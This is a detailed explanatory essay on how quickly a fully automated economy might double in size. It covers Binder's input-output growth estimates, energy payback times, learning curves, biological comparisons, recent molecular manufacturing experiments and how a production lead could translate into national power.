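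QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* explains von Neumann's own model, in which industries use up goods in one period and have their products in the next. Growth is therefore a factor per period instead of a continuous rate. Von Neumann also proved that such an economy has prices at which the interest rate equals the growth rate. If the economy doubled every year, the interest rate would be 100% a year. A factory that took 20 years to repay its cost would then be a very bad investment, so today's factories are a poor guide to what such an economy would build.

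### The cost of replacing the workers

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of a series, Binder applies the equation to 398 American industries. The data cover $27 trillion of private equipment and buildings. Binder adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power stations, because private industry can't work without them. If labour were free and plants kept their present hours, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years.

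Labour wouldn't be free, because somebody would have to build the robots and computers. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot works nearly around the clock and so replaces about four full-time workers, each costing $70,000 a year:

$30,000 / (4 × $70,000) ≈ $0.11

A $425,000 server, which Binder assumes can do the thinking of 30 people at once, replaces about 130 workers for the same reason. That is about 5 cents of equipment for each dollar of yearly wages. Physical work needs both a robot and computing, so replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes roughly 15 cents of equipment. This lowers the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56.

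If costs are ten times as high, Binder calculates that the growth rate falls to 0.33 and the doubling time rises from 15 months to 25. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase in costs wouldn't significantly affect the growth rate, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The higher costs are plausible, since the robots at the Stuttgart summit cost about €250,000 each. Fast growth therefore depends on mass production making robots much cheaper.

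### Running factories around the clock

Many factories stand idle for much of the week. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency if their plants were staffed day and night but still stopped for maintenance. If all industry ran this way, the growth rate would be 0.79 after paying for robots and computing. If every plant, mine and building site worked all 168 hours of the week, the rate would be 1.26.

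Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two. The upper figure is a theoretical limit, because cutting tools wear out and hot equipment has to cool. To reach it, construction equipment, which now runs about 40 hours a week, would have to run more than four times as long. Binder assumes that a machine lasts the same number of years no matter how much it is used. If it wore out in proportion to use, the growth rate would be about 0.025 lower in the emergency case and 0.09 lower at the limit.

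The table shows how Binder's estimates fall as each complication joins the ones above it. All the figures are growth rates per year.

| Complication | Present hours | Emergency hours | All 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining needs twice as much equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New equipment and buildings take time to start work | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
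| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder's main result for 2017 methods is the range of 0.59 to 0.95 in the fourth row, which gives doubling times of 14 to 9 months.

An economy growing this fast would produce a very different mix of output from today's. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, construction from 4.7% to almost 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. Making robots would account for only 1.4%, and most of the work of multiplying them would go into the factories, steel and power they require.

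The result doesn't seem to be specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. The data for Ireland and the United Kingdom were unreliable, but rates for the other 16 ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The average was 0.54, the same as the US rate from these tables. Binder found no reliable data for China, but expects its rate to be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labour and less equipment.

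### Running short of ore and oil

As an economy grows, miners have to turn to poorer deposits. Copper is the most important example among the common metals. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes of it, and nearly all of that is still in use. Duplicating the world's buildings and equipment would take about as much again. The copper content of mined ore would fall from about 0.5% to 0.37%, so producing each tonne of copper would take about 1.4 times as much mining equipment as today. In an economy ten times today's size, the ore would contain about 0.15% copper, and each tonne would take 3.3 times as much equipment as today.

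At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper stops forming separate grains and sits inside ordinary rock, where extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium, which is far more plentiful, long before ores became that poor. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs about half as much. Iron, the main metal in machinery, is barely a constraint. Binder estimates that poorer ores would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02.

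Fuel is a bigger problem. The world has used about 1.57 trillion barrels of oil and has about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels left. Binder estimates that about 500 billion of the barrels used so far went into making existing equipment and buildings. Building as much again would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, including the oil people burned in the meantime. Building enough for an economy five times today's size would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion barrels, more than remains. If oil, gas and other mining all needed five times as much equipment, the growth rate at emergency hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.50, mostly because of oil and gas.

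Gas would last much longer than oil, and coal longer still, and some plants already turn both into liquid fuel. But burning so much of them would do enormous damage to the climate. Industry could instead run on electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants, though these need more equipment than today's power stations. At the costs expected in 2030, and ignoring delays, the growth rate would be 0.50 for nuclear power and 0.45 for solar power with four hours of battery storage.

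Both figures are well below the 0.70 that Binder uses in the table, even though Binder intends the doubled mining costs to cover the switch away from fossil fuels. The range of 0.59 to 0.95 is therefore too high for an economy that no longer burns fossil fuels. The solar figure may also be too high, because four hours of storage isn't enough for reliable power, as Binder agreed when a reader pointed it out. A real grid would mix several sources, so these single-technology figures are only a rough guide.

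### Waiting for new factories

A factory adds nothing to output until it is finished, and this matters much more in an economy that grows quickly. Suppose that each dollar of equipment makes a dollars' worth of new equipment a year, and that the new equipment starts work after a lag of L years. Equipment that starts work today came from the smaller stock that existed L years ago, so the growth rate satisfies

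g = a × e^(−g × L)

Since g appears on both sides, one finds it by trial and error. The table gives the results for two values of a.

| Lag | Growth rate if a = 0.8 | Doubling time | Growth rate if a = 1.6 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 1.60 | 5 months |
| Half a year | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.98 | 8 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months | 0.75 | 11 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months | 0.54 | 15 months |

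Lags reduce growth by a larger proportion when production is more efficient. Doubling a doubles the growth rate if there is no lag, but raises it by only about 45% if the lag is two years. An economy with very productive machines would therefore gain more from building faster than from improving the machines further.

Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. The lag in the formula is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually and the last ones go in shortly before the factory is finished. Binder assumes an average lag of six months for buildings, which corresponds to a year of construction, and one month for equipment. These lags seem reasonable for ordinary factories, but a chip plant or nuclear power station would take longer.

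In the simple formula, a single lag of about 0.3 years reproduces the fall in the annual growth rate from 0.70 to 0.59 in Binder's table. With the same lag, an electrified economy's growth rate would fall from 0.45–0.50 to 0.40–0.44, and the economy would double every 19 to 21 months. This fits Binder's later statement that without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

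### How much would people reinvest?

All these rates assume that the economy puts everything it can into growth. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories also have little use without people to staff them.

Binder estimates future saving with a standard economic rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, for someone choosing between consuming now and consuming more later. In its simplest form, people choose a growth rate of

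(g − ρ) / η

Here ρ measures how impatient they are, and η how strongly they prefer steady consumption to consuming less now and more later. If ρ is small, they reinvest about 1/η of net output. Estimates of η mostly lie between 1 and 2, so they would reinvest between half and all of it. With middling values, Binder's growth rates fall to between 0.32 and 0.57 per year, which gives doubling times of 1.2 to 2.2 years.

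In Binder's later article, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. That implies a growth rate of about 0.8 per year with full reinvestment, towards the upper end of the range. An electrified economy working emergency hours and reinvesting half its output would take about three years to double.

The Ramsey rule describes a single planner, and real owners might behave differently. If they expected to lose their factories to a war or a change of government, they might prefer to consume rather than reinvest. Competition would encourage them to reinvest. If two countries started at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 a year, the one that reinvested everything would be about 2.2 times as large after two years as the one that reinvested half.

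### Starting from today's economy

The von Neumann growth rate applies only to an economy with the right mix of industries, and today's economy is far from that mix. It has too many houses, shops and offices and not enough machine-tool factories. In the second part of the series, Binder calculates how long changing the mix would take.

A simplified version treats the automated economy as a separate sector that reinvests all its own output and also receives a fixed share s of today's yearly output. If k is the value of the equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output, the sector matches the size of today's economy after

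T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s) years

Suppose g is 0.6 and k is 3. If s is 13%, roughly what the United States now invests in equipment, buildings and housing, T is 4.5 years. If s is 0.1%, T is 12.5 years. Binder's figures are about five and twelve years. Cutting the investment to less than a hundredth delays the result by only about eight years because the sector soon supplies most of its own growth. Automated industry could therefore grow large even in a country where most investors avoided it, provided the technology worked.

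Binder's full model covers 71 industries and keeps consumption from falling below its present level. Machinery and metals double within months, because today's economy makes so little of them that it can easily divert enough resources to expand production. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest, since they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Binder treats their output as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows when utility output would double and quadruple if industry worked emergency hours.

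| Share of output invested | Lag before new equipment starts work | Energy output doubles | Energy output quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | more than 10 years |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible time for the first doubling. The second is faster because by then the economy has built up its heavy industry. Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't help, since the factories that make machinery can't expand faster. Tearing down existing buildings and reusing their materials would save a few months at most, because most of the surplus is housing, which people need and is of little use for building factories.

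The model starts when machines can already do every job, so it leaves out the years companies would spend getting robots to work. It also assumes a planner who knows in advance which industries will be short of capacity, while real investors would sometimes build the wrong factories or wait to see whether demand lasted. On the other hand, companies might expand robot and machinery production before full automation arrived, which would give the economy a head start. Binder doesn't estimate the size of either effect, so four to five years is a reasonable central figure only if they roughly cancel out.

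The model also keeps today's methods of generating power. If the new power stations had to be solar or nuclear, energy output would probably take longer to double, because those stations need more equipment.

### Existing methods that would suit robots better

Companies chose their present methods to save on expensive human labour. With cheap robot labour and very high interest rates, other methods would make more sense. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates how much faster the economy could grow if companies could choose among methods that already exist or that American industry once used.

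The best-supported change is to stop providing for people at work. Automated companies wouldn't need offices, payroll departments, staff lunches or cabs on their excavators. Removing these from the tables raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Both figures assume emergency working hours, no permit delays, and construction as fast as the fastest projects on record.

Binder also considers three less certain changes:

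- **Better management.** In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant near the top produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average one. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the difference between plants, since much of the rest reflects location, pricing and errors in the data.
- **Less durable equipment.** An economy that doubled every year would grow about a billionfold over the 30-year life of a machine. Making a cheaper machine that wore out sooner would usually be better, because most of the long-lived machine's output would come when it no longer mattered.
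- **More labour and less equipment.** Robots and computing would cost about 8% as much as human workers, so companies could use more labour and fewer specialised machines.

All four changes together give a growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41. The estimates for durability are especially weak. Anthropic's AI model Claude supplied the figures for how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be, and Binder says no measurements support them.

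Old production methods give more direct evidence on the last change. American input-output tables go back to 1947, and the free-labour growth rate calculated from them has more than halved since then. Over those decades, manufacturers replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also increased the equipment needed for each dollar of output. In Binder's illustration, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers would suit a robot economy better than a modern one with five, because it needs less machinery for each ton of steel.

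For each of 97 goods, Binder had a computer choose the best production method from five separate years between 1947 and 2017. Other goods, such as business services, had changed too much to compare.

| Methods used | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without provision for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also older methods, for the goods that are easiest to compare | 1.12 | 7 months |
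| Older methods for all 97 goods, with better management and less durable equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The slower end is much better supported. The figure of 1.12 rests mainly on goods measured in tons or kilowatt-hours, such as aluminium and electricity. The fastest figures also rely on comparing machinery prices across decades and on doubtful estimates of durability.

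All the figures in the table also leave out depletion and consumption. At these speeds, an economy would exhaust cheap oil within a few years and have to electrify while still growing. If owners reinvested only half of net output, even a growth rate of 1.12 would fall to around 0.6, and the doubling time would be a little over a year.

The older methods might also perform worse than the tables suggest. Binder assumes that plants in every year could raise their output by the same proportion by working longer hours. If factories in 1947 already ran for more of the week than those in 2017, this assumption overstates what the 1947 methods could achieve.

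### Simpler estimates

Forethought reached a similar answer to Binder's first one by two shorter routes. One compares the value of factories with what they produce. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. (The essay has "bn" for both figures, but billions would be a thousand times too small.) Hence

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Manufacturing would take 2.1 years to replace its own equipment if it didn't expand along the way. Davidson and Hadshar treat this as a doubling time of about two years, then reduce it to a year or less because AI could run the factories better. If new equipment went to work immediately, doubling would take only ln 2 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years, before allowing for wear. But the estimate is too optimistic in that it leaves out the power stations and mines that supply the factories. Power stations need especially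 large amounts of equipment relative to their output.

The other method estimates how long a robot would take to earn back its price. If a manual worker earns $40,000 a year, and a robot does six times as much by working day and night under expert control, its work is worth $240,000 a year. A $100,000 robot would then pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because the robots would also have to pay for new factories. If a factory's cost is normally spread over ten years of production, robots that had to double in number in one year would need to cover it within that year. Davidson and Hadshar then lower the estimate to about a year or less because AI labour would be cheap.

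The essay's main text puts the first doubling time at around a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years". The longer figure is easier to defend for the early stage, when the economy would still have the wrong mix of industries. The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the comparison of factories with their output, and that comparison uses the same official data as Binder's model.

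An earlier, more independent estimate comes from a growth model that the economist Robin Hanson built in 2001. In it, machines at first make workers more valuable and later replace them. Growth then becomes at least ten times as fast, because the economy can make machine workers as easily as other equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists the model among those consistent with a doubling time of about a year. The model represents the economy with a few broad quantities, so it supports the general mechanism but can't show which industries would limit growth.

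### A maximum growth rate is not a forecast

Binder's calculation assumes full automation and doesn't estimate whether it will happen. When Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, he thought the work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was. The equation contains no information about whether a robot can thread a cable or repair a furnace. If some essential industrial tasks kept needing people, the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe could hold growth well below these rates.

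*The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology, not economics. This goes too far, because owners and governments would still decide how much to build. An economy with Binder's rate of 0.59 that reinvested only a tenth of its net output would take about ten years to double, even with every job automated.

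*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. It finds most of them unlikely to be decisive and considers explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but concludes that nobody should yet be highly confident of it. Binder's later work answers some of the doubts about physical bottlenecks, but is much less help in judging how strictly governments would regulate automated industry or how soon robots will be able to do all the work.

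## How much could better technology shorten the doubling time?

With existing production methods, a fully automated economy might double in a few months to about three years, depending on where it gets its energy and how much its owners reinvest. Forethought argues that better technology could eventually reduce this to weeks or days. A detailed engineering estimate supports such speeds only for energy. For other industries, the evidence comes from cost trends, comparisons with living things, and designs for machines that nobody has built.

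### Energy payback time

Industry uses energy for everything it makes, including new power stations and solar panels. The energy payback time of a power source is the time it needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 MJ to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all its output went into making more panels, the energy supply could grow by no more than a tenth per day:

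maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

With continuous growth, a payback time of ten days gives a doubling time of at least 10 × ln 2, or about seven days. An economy might grow faster than its energy supply by wasting less energy, but it couldn't do so for long.

In the fourth part of the series, from June 2026, Binder calculates payback times for today's industries, including everything they buy from one another. Steelmaking has a payback time of 18 days and machine-tool making 29 days. Electricity takes about a month to repay itself if it comes mostly from fossil fuels, but 1.6 years if it comes from today's solar panels. Solar power then limits growth more tightly than any other industry. The whole economy could grow at 0.48 a year, doubling in about 17 months, compared with 1.15 a year, or about seven months, with fossil fuels. (These rates apparently leave out construction delays.)

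### Solar power designed for fast growth

More efficient factories wouldn't shorten the payback time much, because the best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. Binder saves energy mainly by using less material. Most of a modern solar panel's mass is there to help it survive outdoors for 25 years, but in an economy that doubled every few weeks, a panel would need to last only a year.

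Binder's panel is a plastic film that robots would unroll and staple to the ground. It weighs 100 grams per square metre and contains two very thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well. Each square metre takes 4.1 MJ to make and produces 40 watts, averaged over day and night:

4,100,000 J / 40 W ≈ 102,000 seconds, or 1.2 days

Making the equipment to deliver the power takes far more energy than making the film. Suppose the system must supply steady power to a factory 1,000 km away. For each watt delivered, the panels take 0.15 MJ to make, the batteries 0.17 MJ, and the cables, converters and transmission towers 0.57 MJ. The total is about 0.90 MJ, so the system takes 10.4 days to deliver as much energy as was used to make it.

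Factories have to make all this equipment, and building them takes energy too. In a slow-growing economy, a smelter spreads its own energy cost over decades of production. In a fast-growing one, most smelters are new and have produced little. Binder adds up this cost for 36 manufacturing processes and finds that the payback time, in days, rises to

10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. Since g can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time, the highest possible value is about 0.054 a day, which means doubling in 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to build the factories and process the materials raises this to 16 days.

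| Solar design | Energy payback time | Doubling time with factories included | Doubling time with delays as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, daytime only | 1.7 days | 7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with batteries | 4.3 days | 7 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, daytime only | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with batteries | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

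The estimate is fairly robust to changes in its assumptions. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's, doubling would take 32 days instead of 13, excluding delays. Even with transport delays of up to 12 days at every step of the supply chain, the doubling time for all four designs would be about a month or less.

However, some of the technology isn't ready. Perovskite cells with two absorbing layers have converted 28% of sunlight into electricity in laboratories, but nobody makes them on a large scale, and Binder's cells would have to survive a year outdoors under a thin film. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They use a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, far less than a year. A simpler catalyst would work almost as well, returning about 50% of the stored energy instead of 55%. The figures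 for the factories' sizes and construction times are also rough, because Binder had Claude estimate them.

Doubling every 16 days could transform the economy, but it couldn't last long on Earth because materials and land would become scarce after a few doublings. The world now uses about 18 TW of energy. A system of this kind that supplied 100 TW would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain, though seawater holds plenty of iodine and other perovskites may not need caesium. Covering all the world's land with such a system would supply about 6,000 TW. Reaching that level from today's 18 TW would take 8.4 doublings, or about four and a half months.

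The 16-day figure also applies only to energy. If energy were free and every other industry kept its present methods, Binder's growth rate would rise from 1.15 to only about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Industries such as steel and machine tools would then limit growth, and they would have to reproduce about ten times faster for the whole economy to double in 16 days. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably reach that speed, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains.

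Better solar power would help most by removing the slowdown caused by giving up fossil fuels. It could cut the doubling time of a solar-powered economy from about 17 months to about six, even if nothing else improved.

### Learning curves

Other industries would improve too. As companies make more of a product, they usually find cheaper ways to make it. A learning curve measures this as the number of times production has to double before the cost halves. In estimates Forethought collected from several studies, the number is about three for the economy as a whole, one to ten for chemicals and only 0.2 for computer chips, a well-known exception. The investment firm ARK Invest puts it at one for robots, but doesn't publish its raw data.

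Forethought guesses that robots will need between one and five doublings. If a robot takes half as many resources to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the doubling time halves.

Forethought then asks how fast robots could multiply by the time the Earth had no room for more. The limit is energy. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If robots used 5% of this, and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, the Earth could support

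10¹⁶ / 100 = 10¹⁴ robots

Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Forethought did the calculation in 2025, so production could grow by a factor of a billion, or about 30 doublings. The middle column of the table shows the result if the first doubling takes a year.

| Production doublings needed to halve the cost | Doubling time after robot production grows a billionfold | Doubling time if energy production sets the pace |
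|---|---|---|
| 5 (conservative) | about 6 days | 3.4 months |
| 3 (median) | 9 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1 (aggressive) | less than a second | 16 hours |

The aggressive result is impossible for anything like a robot, which couldn't pick up a screw in that time. The learning curve must therefore flatten, and it could do so long before the doubling time falls to days. Costs can't keep halving if much of what remains is the energy needed to make metals, because that energy can fall only by about another factor of two. Lower costs also don't remove every delay, since even a cheap furnace takes days to warm up without cracking.

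A more serious problem is that the industries supplying humanoids are well established, so they have fewer doublings left to learn from. Robot production can double 30 times because it starts from almost nothing, but energy production would reach the same limit of 10¹⁶ watts after growing about 560-fold, or nine doublings. The last column of the table assumes that energy also starts with a doubling time of a year and improves along the same curves. Its doubling time then falls only to weeks or months in the first two cases. Forethought acknowledges that its calculation leaves out factories and infrastructure, and that either could hold back growth if it improved more slowly.

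Learning could still make a large difference much earlier. In the median case, all 30 doublings would take 4.8 years instead of 30, and the first six would account for 3.6 of those years. Whether the final doublings would take hours or days therefore hardly affects the total. The first few matter most, and past learning curves are a better guide to them than to later ones.

### How fast do living things reproduce?

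Forethought also compares robots with living things, which show that complicated objects can copy themselves quickly. Some bacteria double within hours, and the fastest algae and cyanobacteria (bacteria that live on sunlight) double every couple of hours in good conditions.

Algae are the best example of fast reproduction from raw materials, because they need little more than light, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. In the terms used for machines, they have almost complete closure. But Binder points out that they can't generate electricity, carry energy over long distances or hold up a large structure. An economy needs all three, and much of the energy in Binder's solar design goes into long-distance transmission.

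Bacteria and algae also have no brain, and Forethought doubts that anything so simple could build complex machines. It therefore considers animals. At 29 °C, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become 202 in eight days, a doubling time of a little over a day. Rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, can double their numbers in about six weeks.

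These figures assume plenty of food and almost no deaths. They leave out the work of producing the food, which is a large omission. Flies and rats eat complex molecules that other organisms have already made, much as the Molecube robots relied on ready-made parts. A fair comparison would include the plants and yeast the animals eat and the land needed to grow them.

Fruit flies also can't follow instructions. Forethought suggests that small machines might have built-in instincts to stop copying themselves and start building, or might take orders from an AI. Nobody knows how much these abilities would slow their reproduction. The comparisons are good evidence that physics allows soft, wet, fairly small things to reproduce in days, but much weaker evidence about a system that also has to make steel, motors and chips.

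### The case for molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing would use machines the size of large molecules to build products with every atom in a chosen place, taking the speed advantage of small machines as far as possible. Drexler proposed it in 1981 and published a detailed analysis in 1992.

In Drexler's design, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, a tabletop factory weighing about 1 kg takes in a solution of small molecules. Tiny arms, each carrying out about a million operations a second, press reactive molecules against a workpiece so that they bond in the right place. Larger machines join the resulting blocks into bigger ones, and so on through ten stages. If each object consists of a thousand parts, it is about ten times as long as each part, so ten stages are enough to get from the size of a molecule to the size of a car. The factory can make a kilogram of products in about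 an hour, so it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own parts.

The numbers are at least consistent. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and an arm performs 3.6 billion operations in an hour. If each operation adds one atom, the factory needs

5 × 10²⁵ / 3.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms

Freitas and Merkle consider it possible to fit a thousand arms in a cubic micrometre, and at that density the arms would take up only 14 cubic centimetres. Drexler expects one error in a trillion operations. A cubic micrometre of diamond contains about 176 billion atoms, so roughly one in six blocks of that size would have an atom out of place. The factory could discard those blocks or use them where small flaws don't matter.

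A solar-powered economy would take longer than an hour to double, even if its factories could copy themselves in an hour. If each kilogram of products takes 28 MJ to make, about as much as ordinary plastic, each kilogram of factory would need 7.8 kW, or about 190 square metres of Binder's solar film. The film would weigh 19 times as much as the factory, and supplying the energy to copy both would take about 29 hours. Binder concludes that a nanotechnological economy would need weeks to double if it stored power and sent it over long distances, but can't rule out a doubling time of several days if it used power where it produced it.

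### Objections to molecular manufacturing

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He argued that a machine can't control a chemical reaction without controlling all the atoms around it, and that there isn't enough room for the many mechanical fingers this would require. He added that the fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would tend to stick to whatever they held.

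Drexler replied that the design has no such fingers. A tool holds one reactive molecule in position, the workpiece holds its own atoms in place, and the two react through ordinary chemistry. Enzymes guide reactions in a similar way. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials that industry needs. According to *Mechanosynthesis*, the dispute was about whether machines can reliably control reactions by position outside the watery environment of living cells. Both sides accepted that a factory would also need many kinds of tools and ways to correct errors.

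In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council considered whether such factories were feasible. According to an excerpt in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee found their reliability very hard to predict and saw no experiments that could support a prediction, though it didn't call the factories impossible. It recommended doing the experiments, which was reasonable at the time because neither Drexler nor Smalley had direct evidence about the reactions in dispute.

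### Laboratory work in 2025 and 2026

Some of that evidence now exists, mostly from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. The company uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally maps a surface by moving a sharp metal tip across it. The tip can also move atoms, but the arrangement of its own atoms is unknown, so its reactions are hard to repeat.

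Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this problem by reversing the arrangement. Their probe ends in a flat silicon crystal, and tall molecules standing on the surface below it serve as the sharp tips. Because the researchers designed these molecules, they know where every atom is. To carry out a reaction, they

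1. remove a protective iodine atom from one molecule with a voltage;
2. line the molecule up with a chosen atom on the probe;
3. turn off the voltage and bring the two together, a little closer each time, until they react;
4. check the result with a fresh molecule.

They removed a single hydrogen atom in this way in 27 of 28 trials.

Building also requires adding atoms. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms on silicon. A first pair went where the team intended in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team also attached new pairs to existing ones to make chains of four carbon atoms, but the hardest step worked in only 27 of 32 attempts. Their largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms.

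The tool's design makes a large difference. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, where it added carbon in only 54% of attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They redesigned the tool, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, so that it would remove silicon, and it succeeded in all 163 attempts. They then removed about ten atoms in sequence.

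These results count strongly against the broad form of Smalley's objection. A single tool controlled the reactions by position, without water, enzymes or a voltage during the critical step. But the experiments took place in a vacuum, mostly at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and produced small changes to a flat surface. Nobody has yet built a moving part this way, let alone a tool that can make another tool.

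Reliability and speed are also far from what a factory would need. With a 93% success rate per step, a structure that took 100 steps would have about one chance in a thousand of being error-free. Blue and colleagues have begun to correct errors by removing stray silicon atoms, but Drexler's design assumes far fewer errors before any correction.

The best comparison for speed comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where an AI learned to run a conventional tunnelling microscope. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that the AI arranged 37 molecules into a honeycomb in 25 hours, using about 900 moves of roughly a minute each. A person occasionally had to repair the microscope's tip. Drexler's arms would work about 60 million times faster. At one atom a minute, a single tool would need more than 300,000 years to build one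 cubic micrometre of diamond.

Faster methods exist for simpler tasks. Researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge used an electron beam to move tens of thousands of atoms in minutes at room temperature, according to MIT News (2026). They rearranged atoms inside an existing material, which is easier than building a machine from separate molecules.

A factory could also use enormous numbers of tools at once, if something could make them. In 2000 the company Zyvex designed a tiny robot arm that would assemble a second arm on a facing surface. The two arms would then assemble two more, and so on. But as Freitas and Merkle explain, a process like chipmaking would have to supply the parts and lay them out in exactly the right places, so making the arms smaller would not remove the problem of closure.

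The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distinguishes this "hard" route from a "soft" one that uses biological molecules such as DNA, which can fold themselves into chosen shapes. Drexler originally proposed starting with proteins, but for decades they were too difficult to design. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that AI has removed that obstacle. Proteins can also hold reactive molecules in place, as enzymes do. But they are soft, so engineers would have to use them to make stiffer materials and better machines over several generations.

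Drexler still expects that such factories will require a long series of developments, at a pace that depends on AI. He also thinks the factories matter less than they might seem to, because ordinary robots and automated research would expand what people can make in broadly similar ways.

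## Who would gain power if machines multiplied quickly?

Automated factories could change who holds power even if nobody builds molecular factories. Military planners used Leontief's input-output tables to study how fast industry could switch to making weapons, and Binder thinks military power still depends on industrial capacity. An automated economy would need no workers to make weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them, so a state with few people could have more firepower than a much more populous rival.

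### What a two-year lead is worth

Binder calculates that a two-year head start gives a country four times the production of its rival if both economies double every year. For two countries that start at the same size and grow at the same rate, the general rule is

ratio of outputs = 2^(lead / doubling time)

The table compares two such countries at the end of the leader's two-year head start. The weapons column assumes that each country starts with a stockpile worth 20 years of its original weapons production and spends a constant share of its output on adding to it.

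| Doubling time | Leader's output (follower = 1) | Leader's weapons (follower = 1) | Share of the leader's industry a rival must destroy to cancel the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.4 | 1.02 | 29% |
| 2 years | 2 | 1.04 | 50% |
| 1 year | 4 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 4 months | 64 | 2.3 | 98% |

A doubling time of four years is slightly longer than Binder's estimates imply for an electrified economy that reinvests half its output. Binder expects output to double roughly every year with 2017 production methods, so doubling every four months would require methods better suited to robots.

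The fourfold figure is too high for the first few years, while the economy still has the wrong mix of industries. If electricity output doubles in four years and again in the next two, as Binder expects, then after six years the leader will produce only twice as much electricity as a rival two years behind. The gap in robots and machine tools could be wider.

Starting size also matters. If the follower starts with twice as much industry as the leader, the leader ends up only twice as large as the follower when industry doubles every year, and still smaller when it doubles every four years. This could be a problem for the United States. According to ChinaTalk's *Economic Security Megapod*, machine tool manufacturing has moved from the United States to Asia over the past 30 years, mostly to China, and some of these tools are the only machines that can make certain industrial inputs.

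### When factories become military power

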